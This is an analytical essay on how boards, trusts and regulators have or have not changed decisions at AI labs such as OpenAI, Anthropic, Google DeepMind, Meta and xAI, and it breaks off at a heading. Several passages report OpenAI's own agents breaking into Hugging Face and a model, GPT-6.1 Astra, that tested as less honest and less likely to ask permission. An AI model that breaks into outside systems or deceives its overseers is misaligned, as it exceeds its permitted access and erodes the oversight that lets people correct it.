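OpenAI originally intended to end the nonprofit's control. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could treat the money as debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. That December it proposed that the nonprofit exchange its control for shares and use the proceeds for separate charitable projects. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment.

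Former employees, academics and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent a separate petition in April 2025. On 5 May the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable purpose and its planned changes.

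The Delaware Department of Justice says in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have an interest in claiming credit, but these two did have leverage. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, and Kathy Jennings had been reviewing the plan since October 2024. No attorney general could have played this role if OpenAI's founders had set up an ordinary company in 2015. Their choice of a charity therefore limited what OpenAI could do ten years later, though state officials enforced that limit at least as much as the board did.

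Investors were more flexible than OpenAI's leaders had suggested. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the recapitalisation, although the nonprofit still appointed the board. Perhaps investors had mainly wanted the profit cap removed.

### What California and Delaware obtained

Both states secured the Foundation's control of the company's board, the directors' special duty on safety, and the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, sets out how these arrangements are supposed to work.

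The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell itself, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors. The company must also sign a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

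Several terms give outsiders a better view of what happens inside the company:

- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. This is more frequent and more public than Delaware law requires.
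- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- Within a year of the recapitalisation, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The 21-day rule gives California advance warning but no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The agreement also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. The agreement describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but doesn't describe its power to remove them that way, which leaves room for other shareholders to have a similar removal power.

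Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is an obvious counterexample, but it lasted only days, so it arguably helps Weissman's case as much as it hurts it. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that other experts and advocates had concerns about the deal. No agreement of this kind can fully answer Weissman, because directors may choose not to use the powers it gives them.

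The Safety and Security Committee's authority predates California's agreement with OpenAI. It comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, and the agreement describes the committee's approval right as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general protected a power the committee already had. If OpenAI became more cautious after October 2025, the committee's powers can't easily explain the change.

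### Research, staff and testing

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to publish their research widely, but did not expect to do so forever. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI, and Elon Musk agreed. OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The company withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced its capped-profit arm.

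The largest loss of openness came later, while OpenAI kept its capped-profit structure. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size and described its training data, although outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's servers. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld both, citing competition as well as safety. The big change between the two was ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a very valuable product and led its rivals to hurry. After GPT-4, OpenAI had little openness left to lose, and it became slightly more open when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models two months before the recapitalisation.

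Safety researchers left in at least two waves. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020, less than two years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm, and founded Anthropic. A second wave followed the change of board. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI.

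According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell told the court that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and became more like a product company over time. She describes a gradual change that began before the new directors arrived. Closing a team doesn't prove that fewer people work on safety, because some may do similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI let members of the dissolved teams look for other jobs there, but Campbell did not find a suitable one and left.

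The evidence fits a decline in testing time after 2023 rather well. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a May launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers now had only days to examine new models. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said automation had made its tests more efficient.

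These figures don't measure quite the same thing. The six months for GPT-4 included work to improve its behaviour as well as testing. GPT-4o was a smaller advance, so it may have needed less testing. OpenAI also faced much stronger competition by then. It launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that managers had a commercial reason to keep to the launch date. They might have felt the same pressure under the old directors.

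### The word "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission every year in a public tax form. The Conversation compared these forms and found in February 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the description.

| Document | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Founding announcement, 2015 | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely "to benefit humanity as a whole" |
| Charter, 2018 | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
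| Tax forms for 2022 and 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Tax form for 2024, filed in late 2025 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation, reads the deletion as a sign that OpenAI puts profit ahead of safety. The article quotes no explanation from OpenAI for the deletion, but it does quote the company's website, which says the mission requires advancing "capability, safety, and positive impact" at the same time.

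The new wording on the tax form repeats a sentence from the 2018 charter, and the form isn't the document that binds the directors. California's agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and requires the company to publish the charter, which discusses safety at length. Delaware's announcement describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

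Still, the wording could matter in a close decision about safety, because the company's directors are allowed to consider only the mission in such decisions. If the mission says only that AGI should benefit everyone, a director could sincerely argue that people will benefit most from having the model sooner. The word "safely" would make that argument harder. The loss of the phrase about financial return is easier to explain, since OpenAI had issued ordinary shares to its investors by the time it filed the form.

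### What *Musk v. OpenAI* brought to light

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman, Greg Brockman and the company had broken a charitable trust by building a business with donations meant for a nonprofit. He wanted $150 billion redirected to charity and the for-profit structure undone. OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment on the main claims without a trial, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026.

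The lawsuit produced private documents from the years before the first restructuring. The Verge (2026) lists exhibits that go back to a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed the lab to Musk. The judge's ruling quoted two documents from 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In the first, from September, a colleague told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. The second is a private note from two months later, in which Brockman wrote that he did not want to claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

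OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Musk took such passages out of context and that he had discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself in 2017. Both sides could be right about the documents. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in early 2018 Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into Tesla, and that the other founders refused. Brockman's note is weak evidence of a plan to deceive anyone, since people use diaries to argue with themselves. It is much stronger evidence that OpenAI's leaders were seriously considering a for-profit form more than a year before they adopted one.

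OpenAI's leaders were considering a for-profit structure because of the money it could raise. They believed that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, according to PC Gamer, whose reporter read the trial documents. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Campbell, who was testifying about OpenAI's neglect of safety, also accepted under cross-examination that the company probably needed a lot of funding.

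The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether anyone had broken a trust. The judge adopted its finding. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, so the jurors placed any harm to Musk before the launch of ChatGPT.

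Musk promised to appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, which will make an appeal difficult. Other claims in the case also remain open, and a party usually has to wait until the whole case ends to appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, Musk asked the court for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost, but by August the court had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his stated intention to appeal.

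The remaining claims are mostly about competition. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a mediator is trying to settle them. Musk's companies have another antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, due to go to trial on 15 March 2027. Neither dispute is likely to produce a ruling on the nonprofit's mission.

### Why before-and-after comparison misleads here

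The table sets the main changes in OpenAI's conduct beside the nearest change in its structure.

| Change in conduct | Nearest change in structure | What else was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld the full GPT-2, February 2019 | Capped-profit arm, one month later | Fear of misuse; search for capital |
| Withheld technical details of GPT-4, March 2023 | Capped-profit arm, four years earlier | ChatGPT; a much larger Microsoft investment |
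| Dissolved two safety teams, May and October 2024 | New board, six and eleven months earlier | Departure of the teams' leaders; growth of the product business |
| Shortened tests, according to press reports of 2024–25 | New board, from six months earlier | Competition with Google and others |
| Dropped "safely" from the tax form, late 2025 | Recapitalisation, at about the same time | Agreements with two attorneys general |
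| Paused training and cancelled a release, August and September 2026 | Recapitalisation, ten and eleven months earlier | Break-ins by OpenAI's own agents |

The need for money confounds most of these rows. Training larger models required billions of dollars, so OpenAI created a structure that could take investors' money. The same need gave it a reason to sell products, keep its methods secret and launch before its competitors. OpenAI might have become nearly as secretive if it had found the money while remaining a pure charity. Without the money, it would probably not have trained a frontier model at all, and there would be no releases to compare.

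Microsoft's investments and ChatGPT make the periods even harder to compare. Microsoft put in its first $1 billion a few months after the 2019 restructuring, so the capped-profit company operated only briefly without its largest investor. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the capped-profit period, a year before the board changed. Much of the apparent difference between the old directors and the new ones may be due to OpenAI's growth from a research lab into a company with hundreds of millions of users.

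Managers may also have changed their conduct before the structure changed. Brockman's note shows that they were considering a for-profit form in 2017, and from October 2024, a year before the recapitalisation, they had reason to please investors, who could demand their money back if the nonprofit structure survived unchanged. If managers did change their conduct early, treating the months before October 2025 as a clean "before" period would underestimate the restructuring's effect. In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, which follows OpenAI to late 2024, Feldman and colleagues conclude that its public mission and its pursuit of profit were apparently incompatible. They list OpenAI's decision in early 2024 to remove a ban on military uses of its technology as a case of profit prevailing. But the cap and the nonprofit's control were both still fully in force then, so the decision is better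 evidence that the old structure did little to restrain the company than that changing it had an effect.

Within a year of giving investors ordinary shares in October 2025, OpenAI had stopped some of its training, restricted one leading model, cancelled another and asked Congress for binding safety rules. This record does not fit well with the view that its conduct steadily worsened after the change. The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions could have contributed to these decisions. So could oversight by the attorneys general, who now receive regular briefings and could sue OpenAI if it broke its promises.

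The timing better supports a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's pauses were a response to the discovery that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That discovery came nine months after the recapitalisation, and the company announced no comparable pause in between. In early 2026 it disbanded its "mission alignment" team, as The Conversation notes, citing Platformer. The pauses began within weeks of the break-in. Anthropic, which had not restructured, also paused some of its work that summer after similar incidents. The break-in can't explain everything, because OpenAI had already endorsed the Illinois safety bill, but it explains the pauses better than a change in share classes does.

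## When has a governing body changed a lab's decision?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed break-ins by its own agents. The company's managers, its board, or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could have ordered them. Whoever gave the order, a governing body makes a difference only when it disagrees with the managers.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at the company, namely Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could vote the directors out.

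On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from press reports. Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at noon, and Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, heard only moments before the public. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman resigned in protest. The board clearly caused the dismissal, because it announced the decision itself and Altman would plainly have stayed otherwise.

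OpenAI's senior managers and investors pressed the directors to reverse Altman's dismissal. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the board hired a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told employees that it stood by the dismissal. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of 770 employees, by Fried and Reiter's count, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it, although he had voted for the dismissal. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

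The timing suggests that the employees' threat persuaded the directors, though they could have changed their minds on the merits. They had defended their decision in writing only one day before the letter. They still had their full legal power, but it would have been of little use at a company with hardly any staff. As TIME pointed out, the employees also held valuable equity, so they had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him.

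Some results of Altman's dismissal lasted. Every director except D'Angelo left the board, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer for a time, and Altman did not get his own seat back until March 2024. OpenAI also postponed its store for customised chatbots from November to January, because the crisis had kept it busy and not out of caution. This is the only delayed release clearly connected with the dismissal.

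It is less certain that the board acted to make AI safer. Fried and Reiter say safety concerns were apparently at least part of the reason. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new directors. According to the company's March 2024 summary of the findings, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new directors had an interest in that conclusion, and the full report is not public. The two explanations also overlap, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't supervise safety.

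### What the directors did not know

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In partial defence of OpenAI, the company presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built on technology similar to that of models customers could already use, and few people there expected it to become so popular.

Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman and Brockman had not mentioned the test. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

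If Toner's account is right, OpenAI's board did not know about ChatGPT before its launch and so could not have approved or refused the release. The launch is therefore poor evidence of what directors with a public mission prefer, though it is better evidence that a board can have formal control of a company without being told what it is releasing.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was partly a response to this problem. Altman was a member when the company created it in May 2024, but he left that September, when it became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter. OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety tests of its o1 model before launch.

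Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee had the legal power to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so it could have been responsible for the cancellation. But the public record does not establish that the committee asked for the cancellation, or that managers wanted to release the model and gave way. OpenAI's own tests had shown that the model was less honest than its predecessor and less likely to ask permission, which gave managers sufficient reason to cancel it themselves. The committee may have refused the release, endorsed a decision already made, or only received a report.

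The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but its power over training, which was paused in August and September, is less explicit. The agreements with the attorneys general give it oversight of development and a right to approve actions on safety and security. A dispute over whether that covers stopping a training run would be informative, but none has become public. Without any record of disagreement, the break-ins remain the better explanation for the pauses, whichever body formally approved them.

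The pauses were temporary. By mid-November, OpenAI had resumed training and released a replacement model. Evidence that the committee set conditions for either step would be a better indication of its influence than the pauses are.

### Who represents the trust on Anthropic's board?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to choose directors, but slowly. In May 2024, TIME reported that the trust would be entitled to a second seat that July and a third that November, giving it a majority on a five-member board. The trust chose Jay Kreps, the head of a data company, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. It next appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, on 14 April 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*). Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust then formed a majority.

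The trust therefore took about 17 months to appoint the board majority it had been entitled to. CIOL quotes the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, crediting two departing trustees with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings, which is fair evidence that the trustees really took part in those choices. Whether Anthropic's managers would have chosen other people is unknown. New trustees are also chosen in consultation with the company, so managers have some influence over the choice of both trustees and directors.

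By April 2026 the trust had appointed four of the seven members of Anthropic's board, but only three of the four came from outside the company's management. Fried and Reiter list the fourth as Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. To overrule him, the other three would have needed her vote or that of a director elected by stockholders.

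Even all four of the trust's appointees voting together might not have been enough for some decisions. Fried and Reiter found that Anthropic's charter at the time allowed certain matters to require either 61% of the directors or the consent of a director chosen by investors. Four out of seven is 57%, so the appointees would have needed a fifth vote or that director's consent. The list of such matters was in a private agreement with investors, so it could have covered a few financial transactions or nearly every major decision.

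The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, when Anthropic filed to sell shares. Neither is a founder. The committee gives Narasimhan, one of the trust's appointees, a regular role in safety questions, but no published decision shows what the committee has done.

### The trust and the end of the pause pledge

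Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the company's unilateral pledge to pause, was the trust's best opportunity so far to resist a change that management wanted. The board approves changes to the policy, and the trust has a right to be consulted on them. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026, seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board.

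Given that order of events, a trust-appointed majority can't have approved the change. The trust still bears some responsibility, because the trustees could have filled their seats earlier. They may have objected without success, or they may have agreed with Holden Karnofsky's reasons for rewriting the policy. Without a record of their advice, we can say only that management wanted to drop the pledge and the trust did not prevent it.

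Version 3.2, which gave the trust more say over outside reviews of risk reports, took effect in April, the same month as the new majority. Perhaps the trustees asked for this in return for accepting version 3.0, but managers might equally have offered it to answer public criticism. The timing makes the first explanation only slightly more plausible.

### Notice without a veto

Trustees can influence a release only if they know about it in time. Fried and Reiter found that the charter gave the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. According to a column in Taiwan's United Daily News, the Financial Times reported on 4 September 2026 that Anthropic must also tell the trustees before it launches a new model. The trustees met on their own every week, met managers at most every two weeks, and regularly attended board meetings.

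Trustees who meet this often should have heard of a product like ChatGPT before its launch. They could then advise managers but could not block the launch. If managers ignored their advice, the trust's main remedy would be to replace directors afterwards. Judging a model also requires technical knowledge, and in January 2026 the trust had three members, whose backgrounds were in global health, law and national security. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the original five trustees, had resigned in 2024.

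A person familiar with the trust told the Financial Times that it had not yet drawn a red line or made a major trade-off between profit and the mission. This is a single anonymous account, but it is the most direct evidence available, and it is consistent with the lack of any public refusal by the trust. The account predates Anthropic's pauses of November 2026. Those pauses fit the trust's purpose, but Dario Amodei announced them and had publicly argued for them, so there is no sign that the trust stopped a release he wanted.

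*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised Anthropic for never showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A source told the Financial Times that holders of 85% of the votes could remove the trustees, though this threshold might change when the company listed its shares. Under that rule, holders of just over 15% could block a removal. Fried and Reiter cite Forbes figures that put each of the seven founders' stakes at $7 billion in February 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion. Together the founders held about 13%, which was nearly enough to block a removal, and would have been enough if enough of the remaining stock carried no votes. The trustees seem to have depended heavily on the founders, whom they were supposed to supervise, to keep their positions.

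Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured clients and investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel is more convincing about a sudden dismissal, since the trustees have to work through directors. Hadfield could still be right about a slower conflict, in which directors chosen by the trust lose confidence in the chief executive and the staff take his side.

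### Google's refusal to free DeepMind

Google overruled DeepMind, the lab it owns. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google agreed. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that a confidential agreement would put this board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google has never named the board's members, and the board has made no known public decision.

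DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating with Google for independence, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. They thought a single company should not control technology as powerful as AI, and one of their ideas was to use a legal structure used by nonprofits. Google refused, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told his staff that spring that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

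There is good evidence of both what DeepMind's leaders wanted and what Google decided. The leaders wanted independence, and Google refused, which it could do because it owned the company. DeepMind stayed part of Google, which merged it with Google Brain two years later. It is unclear how an independent DeepMind would have behaved. It might have released chatbots even later than Google did, but it would also have needed money, and OpenAI's history suggests that this need can push a lab with a public mission to commercialize.

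Google announced an eight-member outside ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member had already resigned. The council could only advise, so it had no power to change a release. Employees changed management's decision here, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

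### Have boards ever checked Zuckerberg or Musk?

Meta's board is not known to have stopped or delayed Mark Zuckerberg's release of any AI model. The nearest example of a successful check on him came from a shareholder lawsuit over his voting control. In 2016, Facebook's board approved a new class of non-voting shares that would have let him give away most of his stock and still control the company. Shareholders sued, and their lawyers found that Marc Andreessen, one of the directors negotiating on behalf of the other shareholders, had texted Zuckerberg advice during the talks. Zuckerberg dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. He said that Facebook's higher share price had made it unnecessary, but the timing suggests that the trial influenced his decision.

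The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Kenneth Chenault, then a Facebook director, had proposed an outside committee to study the company's problems and report to the board. Zuckerberg and other directors voted against it, and Chenault later left. This outcome is unsurprising when the founder can replace the directors.

Meta has one outside body that can overrule its managers, the Oversight Board, which it funds through a trust. The board can make the company restore or remove individual posts on its social networks, but its views on general policy are not binding. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, and that April the board could only criticise the company for acting hastily. The board has no power over the release of Meta's AI models.

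xAI offers even less to examine, because in 2023 Musk was the only director, and no later case of directors refusing him has become public. Tesla's shareholders had a chance to object to financing xAI in November 2025. More shares voted for an investment than against it, but with so many abstentions that the advisory proposal apparently fell short of a majority. Tesla invested about $2 billion anyway two months later. The absence of recorded conflict probably means less restraint at xAI than it would elsewhere, since Musk had no independent body there whose refusal he needed to anticipate.

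### Influence that leaves no record

The table shows how few decisions have both a known disagreement and a known result.

| Decision | Body with formal power | What managers wanted | Evidence that the body changed the outcome | Did the result last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Most wanted to keep him | Conclusive | Five days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation, 2026 | OpenAI's safety committee | Unknown | None public | Until a replacement in November |
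| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, 2026 | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | To drop the pause pledge | None public | The pledge has not returned |
| DeepMind's independence, to 2021 | Google | DeepMind's founders wanted it | Strong | Yes |
| Facebook's non-voting shares, 2016–17 | Facebook's board | To create them | Strong for the lawsuit, none for the board | Yes |

A governing body can influence a lab's decisions without leaving a public record. Anthropic says part of its trust's job is to advise the board and management. If a trustee privately warns that a model needs another month of tests and managers agree, the public sees only a later launch date.

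It is hard to tell why Anthropic's trustees have not drawn a red line. They may not need to because managers respect them, or they may not dare to because managers could ignore them. A dated plan that changed after the trustees received notice would help show which is true, especially if earlier documents showed that managers had intended to go ahead.

Managers will drop plans in anticipation of directors' objections only if they believe the directors would act. In 2023, OpenAI's managers saw that directors were willing to dismiss a chief executive, but also that employees could bring him back. Anthropic's managers have yet to see the trust replace a director over a disagreement. The claim that a governing body influences managers without visibly intervening becomes less persuasive with each costly decision in which it could have acted and apparently did not, though outsiders have seen only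 a few such decisions.

A board's public refusal can also be misleading evidence that it restrained management. In February 2025, Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, and its board unanimously rejected the offer. But Altman had already rejected it in public, so the vote does not show that the board restrained him. At most, it shows that a mission gave the directors another reason to refuse a high price.

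Of the two mission-controlled labs, OpenAI is less able to keep internal disagreements confidential. The California attorney general's office can regularly question OpenAI's managers, so a state official could learn of a disagreement that never becomes public. No charity regulator oversees Anthropic's trust, so outsiders would probably learn of a serious conflict there from a resignation, a leak or a change of directors.

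### Can a mission body defeat its own mission?

Fried and Reiter argue that these bodies can do too much, though critics usually worry that they will do too little. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors but were not chosen by them. Because a mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, a company cannot pay guardians according to how well they achieve it. Guardians who answer to nobody may also take risks that harm both investors and the mission, which the paper calls "double trouble".

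Fried and Reiter find only three companies in which such guardians face investors with sharply different interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and Hershey, whose controlling trust needs the chocolate company's profits to support a school. Fortune (2026) reported on their paper while Anthropic was filing confidentially to sell shares.

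When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided to end sales in the West Bank by not renewing the Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law did not let the licensee sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the West Bank. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors could no longer stop the sales.

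OpenAI is the paper's other example. Fried and Reiter think its directors dismissed Altman at least partly to protect the mission, but he returned and most of the directors lost their seats. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter describe both as apparently among the most safety-minded researchers, and write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result".

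The argument is stronger on the risk than on the harm. Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the boycott, but they also mention that it published disappointing results then. One of the articles they cite attributes a 6% fall in the shares to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so that fall accounts for roughly $9 billion, and the boycott may have caused only a small part of the loss. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

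The Ben & Jerry's directors also had successes. In their lawsuit, they claim to have persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008, after Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's had proposed closing it. If so, they changed a management decision and the result lasted for years, but the claim needs confirmation from Unilever's side. After the boycott, they lost on their main demand but obtained a promise to buy Palestinian almonds and $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, though disputes over the recipients followed.

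*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the structure for a different reason, arguing that it exposed Ben & Jerry's social mission to a parent company with other motives and too few checks on its power. On this reading, the guardians failed because they had too little power, since Unilever could give away the Israeli business over their objections. Later events support this view. In 2025, Ben & Jerry's new parent, Magnum, introduced term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

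Both readings can be true. The directors overestimated their power, and a stronger board might have carried out the boycott and done more harm to Unilever. An AI lab following the first reading would give investors a way to remove guardians, while one following the second would make guardians harder to overrule.

The evidence that OpenAI's directors defeated their own mission is weaker still. Sutskever left six months after the dismissal and Murati left after ten, and both could have had other reasons. Their departures may have made OpenAI less careful, but the directors' mission concerned humanity, not the safety of one company. Sutskever's new company says it will build safe superintelligence and nothing else, which could help or harm that mission. Investors nearly lost a great deal, but they later invested far more. To establish double trouble, one would have to know how OpenAI would have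 developed if the directors had kept Altman and their seats. The board might have continued to learn of product launches from Twitter, or it might have become more effective.

Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they admit that they cannot explain why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. They think investors' ability to dissolve Anthropic's trust makes such a crisis much less likely, but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. In May 2026, they also doubted that OpenAI's guardians would cause another crisis soon, because its new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently and engineers could still take an abandoned project to a rival. The pauses later that year led to no known conflict between the directors and investors, which is consistent with that prediction but also with a committee that was doing too little.

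## Where do labs of every form act alike?

Many people in the industry think competition will eventually make all labs behave alike, whoever elects their directors. The labs weakened their pause pledges within a few years of each other. They also moved into military work at about the same time, and in 2026 several called for a slowdown on similar conditions.

Labs may also act alike for reasons other than competition. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They identified three pressures besides market competition. Governments and important customers can force organisations to change. Managers who don't know what works may copy organisations that seem successful. And professionals carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

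### From bans to defence contracts

Four of the labs once had rules against some or all military uses of their models. They relaxed these rules within about 13 months.

| Lab | Earlier rule | Steps towards defence work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Banned "military and warfare" uses | Dropped the ban in January 2024; joined the arms company Anduril in work on drone defences that December; won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 |
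| Anthropic | Banned uses such as weapons design and surveillance | Made exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis in June 2024; offered Claude to US defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon that November; signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 |
| Meta | Banned military use in Llama's licence | Opened Llama to US defence agencies and contractors in November 2024; began developing military headsets with Anduril in May 2025 |
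| Google | Ruled out weapons and some surveillance in its 2018 principles | Removed these limits in February 2025; won a contract with the same $200 million ceiling that July |

xAI, which had no known ban to remove, won a similar contract in July 2025.

Rivalry between the labs explains only part of this. When Google changed its principles, it cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. That argument is about competition between countries and would apply even if Google had no American rivals. Meta opened Llama to the US military days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had already built on the model. The labs also had the same customer in the Pentagon, which offered four of them contracts of the same size.

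### Anthropic's refusal

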